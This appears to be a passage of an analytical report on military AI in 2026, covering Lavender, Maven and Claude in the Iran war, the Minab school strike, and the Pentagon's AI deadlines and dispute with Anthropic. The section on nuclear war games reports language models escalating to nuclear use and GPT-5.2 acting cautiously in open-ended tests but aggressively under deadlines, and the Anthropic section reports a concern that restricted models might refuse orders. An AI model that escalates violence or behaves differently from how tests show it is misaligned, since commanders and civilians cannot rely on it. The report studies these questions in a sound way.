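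## How have AI systems performed in war and in war games?

Wars have provided good evidence of how fast military AI works, but very little evidence of how often it is right. The best-documented cases are Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected militants, and the Maven Smart System, which the United States used against Iran in 2026.

### From sensor to strike

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that the American military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones that are already on a list. A missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel may be in range for only a few minutes, so someone has to find it, identify it and decide what to do very quickly. A headquarters building doesn't move, so analysts can nominate it as a target years before a war, and military lawyers can examine the file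 long before anyone plans a strike.

The process has broadly the same steps either way, though a fixed target can wait for years between them.

| Step | What happens | How a mistake can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications supply data | The pictures are old, or the enemy uses camouflage and decoys |
| Detection | Computer vision marks possible vehicles, weapons and buildings | The model misses an object or gives it the wrong label |
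| Fusion | Software combines the reports on one map | It links a report to the wrong place |
| Listing and ranking | Planners search the target database and sort the results | An outdated entry rises to the top of the list |
| Matching | Software suggests a unit, a weapon and a direction of attack | It underestimates the harm to people nearby |
| Review | Staff confirm the target and weigh civilian harm, and lawyers give advice | Reviewers have too little time, or rely on the same bad data |
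| Decision | A commander approves or rejects the strike | The commander trusts a list that nobody has properly checked |
| Assessment | Analysts judge the damage, and software updates the list | Nobody notices the mistake, so it happens again |

Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the Maven Smart System to combine most of these steps in one program. At a Palantir conference in March, CDAO head Cameron Stanley said that commanders used to consult "eight or nine systems" but could now identify a target, choose how to attack it and act on that choice in one place (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

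According to Klare, Maven's users have been able since late 2024 to use Anthropic's Claude, a language model, to list targets such as radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by importance. After a strike, Maven and Claude together can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Albergotti describes a more limited role for Claude, scanning and summarizing documents.

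In either job, the model may make something up. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. That range probably exaggerates the danger here, because summarizing a file the model is given is easier than answering from memory. But a summary can still omit information that should have stopped a strike.

Human review is supposed to catch such mistakes, but how many it catches depends on what the reviewers can see. Suppose 5% of the entries on a target list are wrong. Reviewers with fresh satellite pictures might catch 90% of the errors, leaving about 0.5% of the approved targets wrong. If they see only the old pictures that produced the errors, they will catch almost none, and the error rate will stay near 5% even if more people review the list.

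### Lavender in Gaza

+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published the most detailed public account of Lavender in April 2024, relying on Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. As Kane and Chaudhry summarize the investigation, Lavender flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, officers put its error rate at 10%, and human reviewers spent about 20 seconds deciding whether to kill each person. The magazine's sources said reviewers used that time mainly to check that the target was a man.

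The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. In 2024, it denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence sources, not a list of people it had approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the 10% figure is accurate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly labeled. The percentage must refer to the people on the list rather than everyone the system looked at, because Gaza has about two million inhabitants and wrongly flagging a tenth of the adults would have produced a far longer list.

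Because those two percentages differ, a system can seem very accurate and still endanger thousands of people. If Lavender assessed one million adults and correctly flagged 33,300 militants, the other 3,700 people on the list would be fewer than 0.4% of the remaining adults. An official could truthfully say that the system was right about more than 99.6% of the people who weren't militants, even though one in ten names on the list was wrong.

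Nobody can work out from Lavender's error rate how many civilians died because of the system. The number could be lower than 3,700, because Israel did not necessarily attack everyone on the list and some of those it attacked will have survived. It could also be higher, because a strike on a correctly identified fighter can kill his children and neighbors, who would not count as errors by Lavender.

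The estimate also depends on how the officers defined a militant. A police officer, a former member and someone who once lent a cousin a phone might all look connected to Hamas in the data, and a definition that included them would make the same list look more accurate. The officers also gave no comparable figure for how often analysts were wrong before they had Lavender.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Twenty seconds is enough time to notice an obvious mix-up, but not to read a file or call a colleague who knows the family. If the officers' account is right, the army knew that about a tenth of the names were wrong and used the list anyway. Lavender would then be a much better example of commanders accepting a known error rate than of software breaking down unexpectedly.

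### What Maven and Claude did in Iran

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

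Klare writes that the White House counted targets rather than strikes, and claimed more than 13,000 over the same period. A single target can take several strikes, so the two counts can't be compared directly. The White House total included about 1,450 industrial sites, 1,500 air defense sites and more than 2,000 command and control sites. The White House maintained that all were legitimate military targets, although The New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian buildings.

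The New York Times (2026), citing officials, reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. This is a narrower role than the word "generate" implies, since that word could suggest that Claude decided what to bomb in Iran. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* explains that specialized analysts usually enter a building in the database years in advance, with several layers of oversight. Planners can later use Maven, with tools such as Claude, to draw a list from that database and reorder it by, for instance, distance or the probability of destroying each target.

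So for fixed targets, the AI was probably sorting through decisions that people had already made, in some cases many years earlier. This makes the speed of the first day less astonishing, since much of the work was already done. The quality of the list would also have depended heavily on whether anyone had kept the entries up to date. People might not review an entry again until someone considered a strike, and there were thousands of potential targets for the opening phase. In March it was still unclear whether anyone had verified each of them.

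### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In April, an Iranian prosecutor announced a death toll of 156, after earlier reports of 168.

The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times, a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

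AI was suspected almost immediately, and on 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target. Officials had already told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile and check target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare old and new satellite images in detail, and that even an internet search would have found the school.

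That argument is plausible, but it is more about what AI could have done than what it did. The military had software for spotting changes in images, and reviewers could have asked for such a check if they had noticed an anomaly. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for one.

In July, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) released a letter from Democratic senators to Hegseth that summarized press reports of more specific, leaked findings. According to these reports, an analyst had noticed by 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the database planners used to develop targets. The senators wrote that, if the reports were true, this was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

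CNN's sources described a different failure, in which senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, so on this account the software worked and people overruled it.

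By August, Kane and Chaudhry had reasonably concluded that the evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a discrete AI error. But the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026), relaying an American news report of 19 September, said that Pentagon investigators had named excessive reliance on AI as one of the causes, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on each target. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

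CCTV has an obvious interest in reporting American failures, and its account is second-hand. But it attributes the findings to American officials, and they fit the earlier leaks better than they first appear to. Commanders could have dismissed general warnings about old intelligence, while lower-ranking staff assumed that Maven would flag any specific target that had changed. The two mistakes would have made each other worse. Apparently some staff believed Maven was checking for such changes, so the absence of an alert would have reassured them, but Maven's maker says it was never meant to do this.

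The investigators' reported finding is therefore that people relied on Maven to do something it didn't do, not that Maven mistook a school for a barracks. This supports Assaad's later argument, that AI amplifies existing failures, much more than her January prediction that brittle systems would misfire. It also gives some support to her complaint about publicity, because staff who hear a system called "revolutionary" may easily overestimate what it checks. But no public evidence shows where the Central Command staff got their expectation.

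The full findings were still secret in the autumn. Cohen wrote that investigators had submitted a report to Central Command in April, but that by early July the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the usual in-depth review of the strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay reflected failures going back years. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to release the investigation until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported the same instruction.

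The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which works to prevent such deaths, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Officials told The Intercept (2026) that the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents like the one in Minab either.

### How accurate is Maven?

The most recent public figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024. Kane and Chaudhry write that Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time in evaluations by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, compared with 84% for human analysts. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. Computer vision has improved since then, but the department has no independent benchmark for measuring how the gap between Maven and human analysts has changed.

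Even in 2024, when Maven scored 60%, it could be useful, but the number of errors left depended on how well people checked its work. Suppose an analyst can label 100 vehicles in the time Maven takes to label 1,000. The analyst gets 84 right, while Maven gets 600 right and 400 wrong. If analysts check all of Maven's labels and catch 84% of its errors, 64 wrong labels remain. If they accept half of its errors because the screen looks authoritative, 200 remain, about three times as many.

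A single accuracy figure also combines two different kinds of mistake. A detector can miss a tank, which may get soldiers killed, or label a bus as a tank, which may get its passengers killed. Two systems could both score 60%, one because it misses many targets and the other because it raises many false alarms, and a commander would need to use them differently.

The newest assessment from inside the military is favorable, but it contains no numbers. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, reported on a 5 November panel with two technology officials. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said that automated target recognition had "really earned its place in our ecosystem". He said that models could now learn in a fraction of the time it took to train analysts, and that this had taken "a huge burden" off people. These gains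 in speed and labor would be unlikely if the system were wrong most of the time, but they could still occur if it were wrong fairly often and people caught the errors.

Damchik was much less impressed by automated analysis, which he said companies had continually overpromised. He said AI could help analysts search and query data faster, but that automated analysis itself "doesn't exist today." Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, blamed inflated expectations on a misunderstanding of AI, which he regards as an aid to people and "not a replacement." Hardiman preferred to say the services were "maturing."

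Damchik's distinction between recognition and analysis helps to explain Minab. Recognition means finding a two-story building in a picture. Analysis means working out that the building inside the old perimeter now has a separate entrance, a football pitch and brightly colored walls because children go to school there. A perfect object detector could have marked the building correctly without correcting the database entry. The skill that might have saved the school is closer to analysis, which Damchik thinks AI still lacks, although software that compares images could have shown an analyst where to look.

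His remarks also complicate the charge of peacocking, because an Army official said in public that a heavily promoted use of AI doesn't work yet. A department trying to hide its weaknesses would be unlikely to encourage that. But he spoke at an industry forum about a whole class of products, and didn't disclose the error rate of any system the Army uses.

### Why people trust the machine

The best-known American example of automation bias predates these systems. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A British inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, so the Patriot's crew believed they were under attack.

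The batteries were working in a largely automatic mode, which Kane and Chaudhry say conditioned their operators to trust the output unconditionally. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the operators had no way to question the sensor data when the system's assumptions failed. This suggests that telling operators to be more skeptical would not have been enough, because an operator with a single screen and a few seconds would still have had to choose between trusting the system and possibly letting a missile hit the battery.

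Kane and Chaudhry argue that the danger is greater with language models, because the Patriot was a mature, narrow system with decades of testing behind it and the models are neither mature nor narrow. The models also write fluent, confident prose. But the comparison favors language models in one respect, because staff planning a strike on a building normally have much more time to check the output than a crew facing an incoming missile, though it is up to commanders whether staff use that time to check.

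Experiments don't always find that people defer to AI. In a series of trials in 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed people simulated battlefield scenes and asked them whether to shoot (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Some participants had "vision AI", software that labels people and objects on the screen. In fairly simple situations, where participants felt confident about what they could see for themselves, the AI made no significant difference.

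This result is reassuring for a soldier looking at a street, and the researchers concluded that some of the ethical alarm about vision AI was premature. They thought some of the optimism was premature too, because the labels didn't improve decisions either. The result is less reassuring about target lists, because an officer in a headquarters who sees a row of coordinates with a recommended weapon has no direct view to feel confident about. The Patriot crews had no direct view either, nor did the Central Command staff who waited for Maven to alert them if something was wrong.

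### Language models in nuclear war games

Researchers can repeat a war game and see every decision in it. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a study in early 2026 in which three language models played the leaders of nuclear powers in Cold War-style crises. The Daily Perspective's *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026), an AI-written news article, describes the design. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. The scenarios included territorial disputes, tests of an alliance and threats to a regime's survival. The models wrote about 780,000 words to explain their moves.

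At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. Three games ended in a full strategic exchange, an outcome that only Gemini chose deliberately. Claude escalated steadily but never chose total war. Payne concluded that the nuclear taboo "doesn't seem to be as powerful for machines as for humans".

The headline figure of 95% is weaker evidence about the models themselves than it seems. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, objected that the simulator appeared to reward escalation strongly. If the rules make restraint a losing strategy, a model playing to win will use nuclear weapons, and so might a general playing the same game. Only games with human players under identical rules could separate the models' own tendencies from the effect of the incentives. In 2024, a Stanford group found that older models were similarly prone to escalate. That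 makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't answer Geist's objection if the Stanford simulation had similar incentives.

Another widely repeated figure is that in 86% of the scenarios, actions went further than the models' stated reasoning seemed to intend. The Daily Perspective treats this as a sign that models "cannot reliably follow their own logic", but it also attributes the errors to a simulated fog of war. If the game made some moves more violent than the models chose, as real accidents might, the figure reflects the game's rules and not the models' reliability.

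GPT-5.2's behavior is more useful for judging brittleness. In open-ended games it was passive, underestimated its opponents and never won. When the game had a deadline, it became aggressive and won 75% of the time. A tester who tried only the open-ended version would have judged it a cautious adviser and not learned how it would act under a deadline, as people must in a real crisis. All three models are now several generations old, and their successors may behave differently, but an army would need to test them under pressure to find out.

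The games also differ greatly from the Pentagon's uses of AI. Payne's models had the powers of a head of state, while Maven sorts targets for officers who decide what to attack. The closest practical equivalent would be a model that advises a headquarters during a crisis and frames the choices so that the aggressive one looks sensible. A human commander could reject that advice, but would have the same weaknesses as the people who review a target list.

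### How much do speed and volume prove?

Central Command's speed shows that Maven worked in a limited sense, because it could not have kept up its pace for 38 days if Maven had crashed constantly or produced lists of nonsense. But speed does not show accuracy, since the strike total includes strikes on the wrong buildings as well as the right ones.

Such speed could still have left time for review, because review time depends on how many people share the work. The table assumes that one person spends an hour on each target. Its rows are the pace of the first day in Iran, the 5,000 targets in a single day that Project Maven now says it can reach, and the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour that intelligence officials have set, all as Kane and Chaudhry report them.

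| Pace | Average gap between targets | Reviewers on duty to give each target an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 42 |
| 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | About 208 |
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 1,000 |

A large headquarters could easily find 42 reviewers, so the first day's figure doesn't prove that anyone rushed. The reports that commanders bypassed warnings for "expediency" are much better evidence of that. Finding a thousand qualified reviewers to work around the clock would be much harder. To reach their goal with the existing staff, officials would have to sharply cut the time spent on each target. At Lavender's reported 20 seconds per target, six people would be enough.

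Even an error rate of 0.1% would mean 13 mistaken strikes among 13,000. If the strike in Minab were the only mistake, the rate would be less than 0.01%, but we can't assume it was. The world learned of that strike because so many children died in one place. A missile that hits an empty warehouse by mistake may never be counted as an error.

Kane and Chaudhry write that no one inside or outside the program can say how many of Maven's object identifications during the campaign were correct. To find out, the Pentagon could randomly sample the strikes, including those nobody has complained about, and have analysts compare what was at each site with what the target file listed. The Defense Intelligence Agency's in-depth review already covers much of that work for individual strikes. But the agency's last famous review, in 2025, contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program,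 and Cohen reports that the agency's director lost his job afterwards.

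## What has the department delivered since January 2026?

Hegseth's strategy set deadlines, which outsiders can check much more easily than the accuracy of a target list. Eleven months later, the department has given chatbots to about half its workforce and moved most of its classified work off a major AI supplier. It has shown very little of the projects meant to change how it fights.

### Which deadlines did it meet?

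The table lists the memorandum's deadlines and three that officials set elsewhere. Two come from promises Hegseth made in January, one about Grok and one about measures of deployment speed. The third comes from a March order to remove Anthropic's products.

| What was due | Date | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on GenAI.mil | January 2026 | It arrived on 31 August | Seven months late |
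| Fast-follow projects, data catalogs, AI Integration Leads | 8 February | Internal lists and appointments | Unknown |
| Measures of deployment speed | 11 February | Intended for internal monthly reports | Unknown |
| AI hiring and talent plans | 10 March | Internal plans | Unknown |
| Benchmarks for model objectivity | 9 April | Intended for use in buying models | Unknown |
| "Any lawful use" language in AI contracts | 8 July | The department demanded it from Anthropic in February | At least partly met |
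| First demonstrations of the seven projects | 9 July | Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the date | Reportedly missed |
| Anthropic products out of department systems | 2 September | About 90% of classified work had moved by 10 September | Late |

The department may have met every deadline marked "unknown". In the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth told offices to send their lists and plans to other officials rather than publish them, so the lack of published documents doesn't mean that anyone failed to deliver. The objectivity benchmarks differ slightly because Hegseth made them a primary criterion for buying models. Companies can't compete on a criterion they haven't seen, so some of them should know whether the benchmarks exist.

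The Barrier Removal Board had no deadline, but it is one of the strategy's clearer results. Kane and Chaudhry credit the strategy with much of the recent progress in clearing the department's self-imposed obstacles, which they call "long overdue for removal". Their praise is more convincing because they also criticize the department's haste.

### The July demonstrations

It isn't certain that the department missed the July date. Kane and Chaudhry didn't say which of the seven projects were late. They also wrote that the department had made no statements about the projects' status, which slightly overstates the case because it had announced the launch of Agent Network in June.

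People had been using GenAI.mil since December, so it can't have missed a deadline for a first demonstration. Agent Network is harder to judge, because the June launch announcement described what its agents would do for commanders but didn't show that any commander had tried them. For Swarm Forge, CDAO published a call for proposals in March and planned quarterly trials, so the first results should have been available inside the department by summer.

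The department has shown less progress on the other four projects. DARPA has described the tactics engine it plans to build for Ender's Foundry. On 23 July, the GenAI.mil task force taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents. That training is related to Enterprise Agents, but it isn't the promised playbook. Officials have done little more than repeat the memorandum's one-sentence descriptions of Open Arsenal and Project Grant.

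Hegseth's order required only that a project's future users carry out the demonstration, not that it be public, so some projects may have met the deadline in secret. But the department could have announced, for example, that five of the seven projects had held demonstrations without revealing anything useful to China. It issues press releases when it adds a chatbot, so its silence about a deadline it set in public is some evidence that projects missed it. The silence is weaker evidence about Open Arsenal, because even the subject of that project's demonstration might be secret.

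### From Gemini to Grok

GenAI.mil has delivered the most of the seven projects, partly because the department had already launched it, with Google's Gemini, on 9 December 2025. In *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Department of War, 2025), officials declared that AI had "reached all desktops" in the Pentagon and on American bases around the world. Michael later said that 80,000 people in the department were using commercial AI tools in December, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026). That was about 2% of the workforce.

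In the launch announcement, the department also assured staff that Gemini would check its answers against Google Search "to ensure outputs are reliable". Searching helps a language model avoid inventing facts, but it can't ensure reliability, because the model can find an inaccurate page or misread what it finds. The department gave no error rate with or without the search.

In December, the Department of War announced an agreement with xAI in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* and aimed to first deploy Grok in "early 2026". It said users would also get real-time information from X, Musk's social network, giving them a "decisive information advantage". Grok did not arrive until 31 August, the same day as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The department's launch announcement for Grok did not mention X and suggested more modest uses, such as market research for procurement staff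 and supply chain management for logisticians.

Grok took about eight months to get from a signed agreement to its first users on the platform, even though Hegseth had promised it in a speech. The delay raises doubts about his rule that new models should reach users within 30 days of their public release. But a first security approval is harder than an update to a model that already has one, and eight months is quick for a process that Kane and Chaudhry think usually takes at least a year.

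The department has also only partly kept its promise to provide these models "at all classification levels". Vincent reported that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Gemini at Impact Level 5, a security standard for sensitive but unclassified data. People who work with classified data have to use models on separate networks, under different arrangements.

### How many people use it?

Officials and reporters have published a series of user figures for GenAI.mil, but the figures don't all count the same thing.

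| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | Personnel using commercial AI tools |
| May 2026 | More than 1.4 million | Users, who had sent 65 million prompts in five months |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | Personnel using commercial AI tools |
| Early July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Users |
| 31 August 2026 | Over 1.7 million | Unique users "onboarded" since the launch |
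| September 2026 | More than 2 million | Users in one week |

The July figure comes from Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. The rise since December is large by any count, but the 1,775% in Rogelberg's headline is so high mainly because it is measured from the launch month. Rogelberg calculated that 43% of staff were using AI in June, based on a total workforce of about 3.5 million.

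Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, called the platform's 1.5 million users "daily users", which is almost certainly wrong. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt a day, they would have reached 65 million prompts in about six weeks, but the platform's users took five months. Many of them had joined late, but even so, most of the 1.5 million can't have been using it every day.

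The September figure is also hard to reconcile with the August one. If only about 1.7 million people had ever joined by 31 August, the September figure would require hundreds of thousands more to sign up within weeks, and nearly everyone who had ever joined to log in during the same week. It seems more likely that officials changed what they were counting, though the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have attracted many users.

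### What are the users getting out of it?

Even a perfect count of users would measure adoption, not military value. It would give equal weight to a sergeant who tried Gemini once in January and a planner who relies on it every day, and it would include people whose boss made them use it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official whose staff could no longer submit work unless they had "run it through AI at least once". The official's reason, that using AI well takes practice, was sensible. But every member of that team now counts as a user, whether or not the AI improves anything.

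Much of the work is ordinary office work. The department expected ChatGPT to help with documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and Vincent's examples included filling out travel forms. Making these tasks less tedious is useful, but the number of people using the tool does not measure the department's ability to win a war.

When officials describe how AI saves time, their favorite example is drafting the reports that Congress requires from them. The Government Accountability Office counted about 500 such reports in 2000 and 1,400 in 2020. According to Rogelberg, Michael said AI could draft one in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time. He was describing what he could ask the software to do, not the results of a trial, and he didn't say whether the five hours included checking the draft.

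If Michael's numbers applied to all 1,400 reports, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, about as much as 131 full-time employees work. That would be a real gain, but less than 0.01% of the department's labor.

Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, said he asked a short-staffed team to write a report to Congress with GenAI.mil, and that about a week later they told him it was "the best report we've written in the past five years". But the team was judging its own work, and Glassman didn't identify the report, so outsiders can't compare it with the earlier ones. A fair test would have members of Congress or their staff compare old and new reports without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. They could also judge whether the reports had become more informative or merely longer.

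One of Vincent's anonymous sources warned the department not to "oversell where we are in the AI journey". This official pays for Claude at home and estimates that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes with it. GenAI.mil wouldn't let the official build agents, work inside an email inbox or connect other software to the models. Other staff have learned to build agents on government systems, so access may vary between offices. But if the official's estimate is roughly right, the department has given many people a much weaker tool than they could buy themselves.

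### The break with Anthropic

The department had also planned to put Claude on GenAI.mil, but a dispute with Anthropic ended that plan. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute as a federal appeals court described it. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February.

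On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", meaning that having it in the department's systems could endanger national security. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. When Hegseth made the determination, his forces were using Claude to help sort targets in the war against Iran, which had begun on 28 February.

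Anthropic and Hegseth were worried about different kinds of unreliability. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so it feared that Claude would attack the wrong target. Hegseth argued, and the appeals court accepted, that a model with too many restrictions might refuse an order or shut down in the middle of an operation. A military has good reason to fear both failures, and a model could pass a test for one while failing a test for the other.

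Anthropic's warning is relevant to Assaad's critique because companies rarely tell customers that a product isn't good enough for a job. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Its warning is therefore more believable than a supplier's praise, though the company also benefits from a reputation for caution and may not have expected such a severe penalty. The warning covers only autonomous weapons, not the decision support that Claude was providing in Iran.

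The dispute also forced the department to replace a model that was already built into its own systems and those of its contractors. It missed the 180-day deadline of 2 September, though probably not by much. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. He said the department had moved all the work on Maven "months ago".

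This commitment required a larger sacrifice than any other the department made all year, because Hegseth gave up a leading model to establish that suppliers can't limit how the military uses their products.

Michael said the change had "been great" for Maven's users, who liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both". He had been on the department's side of the dispute, and he was comparing new versions of ChatGPT with whatever version of Claude the users had before. He mentioned speed and popularity but not the models' accuracy.

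### Where the lawsuits stand

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order by Hegseth that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. But the department could still choose to stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026) emphasized in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

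On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work.

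Anthropic asked the court to reconsider on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. Even if Anthropic wins, the department has already done most of the work of replacing Claude, and no court is likely to make it switch back.

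### Eight vendors and a presidential memorandum

Michael admitted that, regardless of the dispute, relying on a single model had been a mistake because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. On 1 May the department expanded the list of frontier AI vendors it allows on its most classified networks from one to eight. Rogelberg names them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several of these companies are better known for chips or cloud computing than for their own models, so the department has fewer than eight serious alternatives to Claude.

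The longer list should still make the department less vulnerable to a quarrel with one company. If another supplier objects to "any lawful use", commanders will be able to turn to a competitor, so suppliers will also have less power to insist on limits. As a signal, the list requires fairly little commitment, because letting a company onto a network doesn't oblige the department to buy much from it.

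On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which put the president's authority behind some of Hegseth's policy. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and required agencies to deploy new models within a month. It also made assurance one of its four pillars, meaning that AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and comply with the law.

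Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither made an office responsible for assurance nor directed any money to it. Their objection is persuasive, because officials can tell when they have missed a one-month deadline but not when they have fallen short of an undefined standard of robustness. This makes the part about assurance closer to an announcement than to a real commitment like the one on speed, which Hegseth can't waive as he could his own order because it comes from the president.

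### Money, drones and a new command

Hegseth promised "substantial resources" for computing but didn't say how much the strategy would cost. In the January memorandum, he named two sources of extra money but gave no figure for either. One was the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, and the other was a "Joint Acceleration Reserve" of funds withheld from other budgets. The reserve would be the better evidence of commitment, because officials elsewhere in the department would have to give up money for AI.

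Before the strategy existed, the department requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in its fiscal year 2026 budget, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles rather than language models. Trump's proposed $1.5 trillion defense budget for 2027 is too broad to show how much he wants to spend on AI, and a budget request commits no money until Congress appropriates it.

The department set out a clearer plan to spend money in September, when it announced the winners of the second "Gauntlet", a competition between makers of small drones. It now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from them, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Holding a competition before buying is a good way to separate strong products from weak ones, which a press release can't do. But the plan will become a costly commitment only as the department orders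 and pays for the drones, and a small drone doesn't necessarily contain much AI.

In October the department also announced an earlier-stage project, a pilot program that will use AI to manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). In a memo, the department blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction". If the pilot led to faster declassification, it could eventually help outsiders judge the department's AI, but software that marks too much as secret would make that harder.

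The biggest announcement was Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in a speech on 30 September. It would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, with some of the powers of a separate armed service. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* that the command would begin work in late 2027. Hegseth named the planning team Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army.

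*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November in which the team's leaders set out their deadlines. They planned to send guidance to the force and direct the services on careers in robotics by 4 December, consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027. The command is supposed to reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027. As in January, most of the early deadlines are for guidance, consultation and an appointment, so the team could meet all of them without fielding any new drones.

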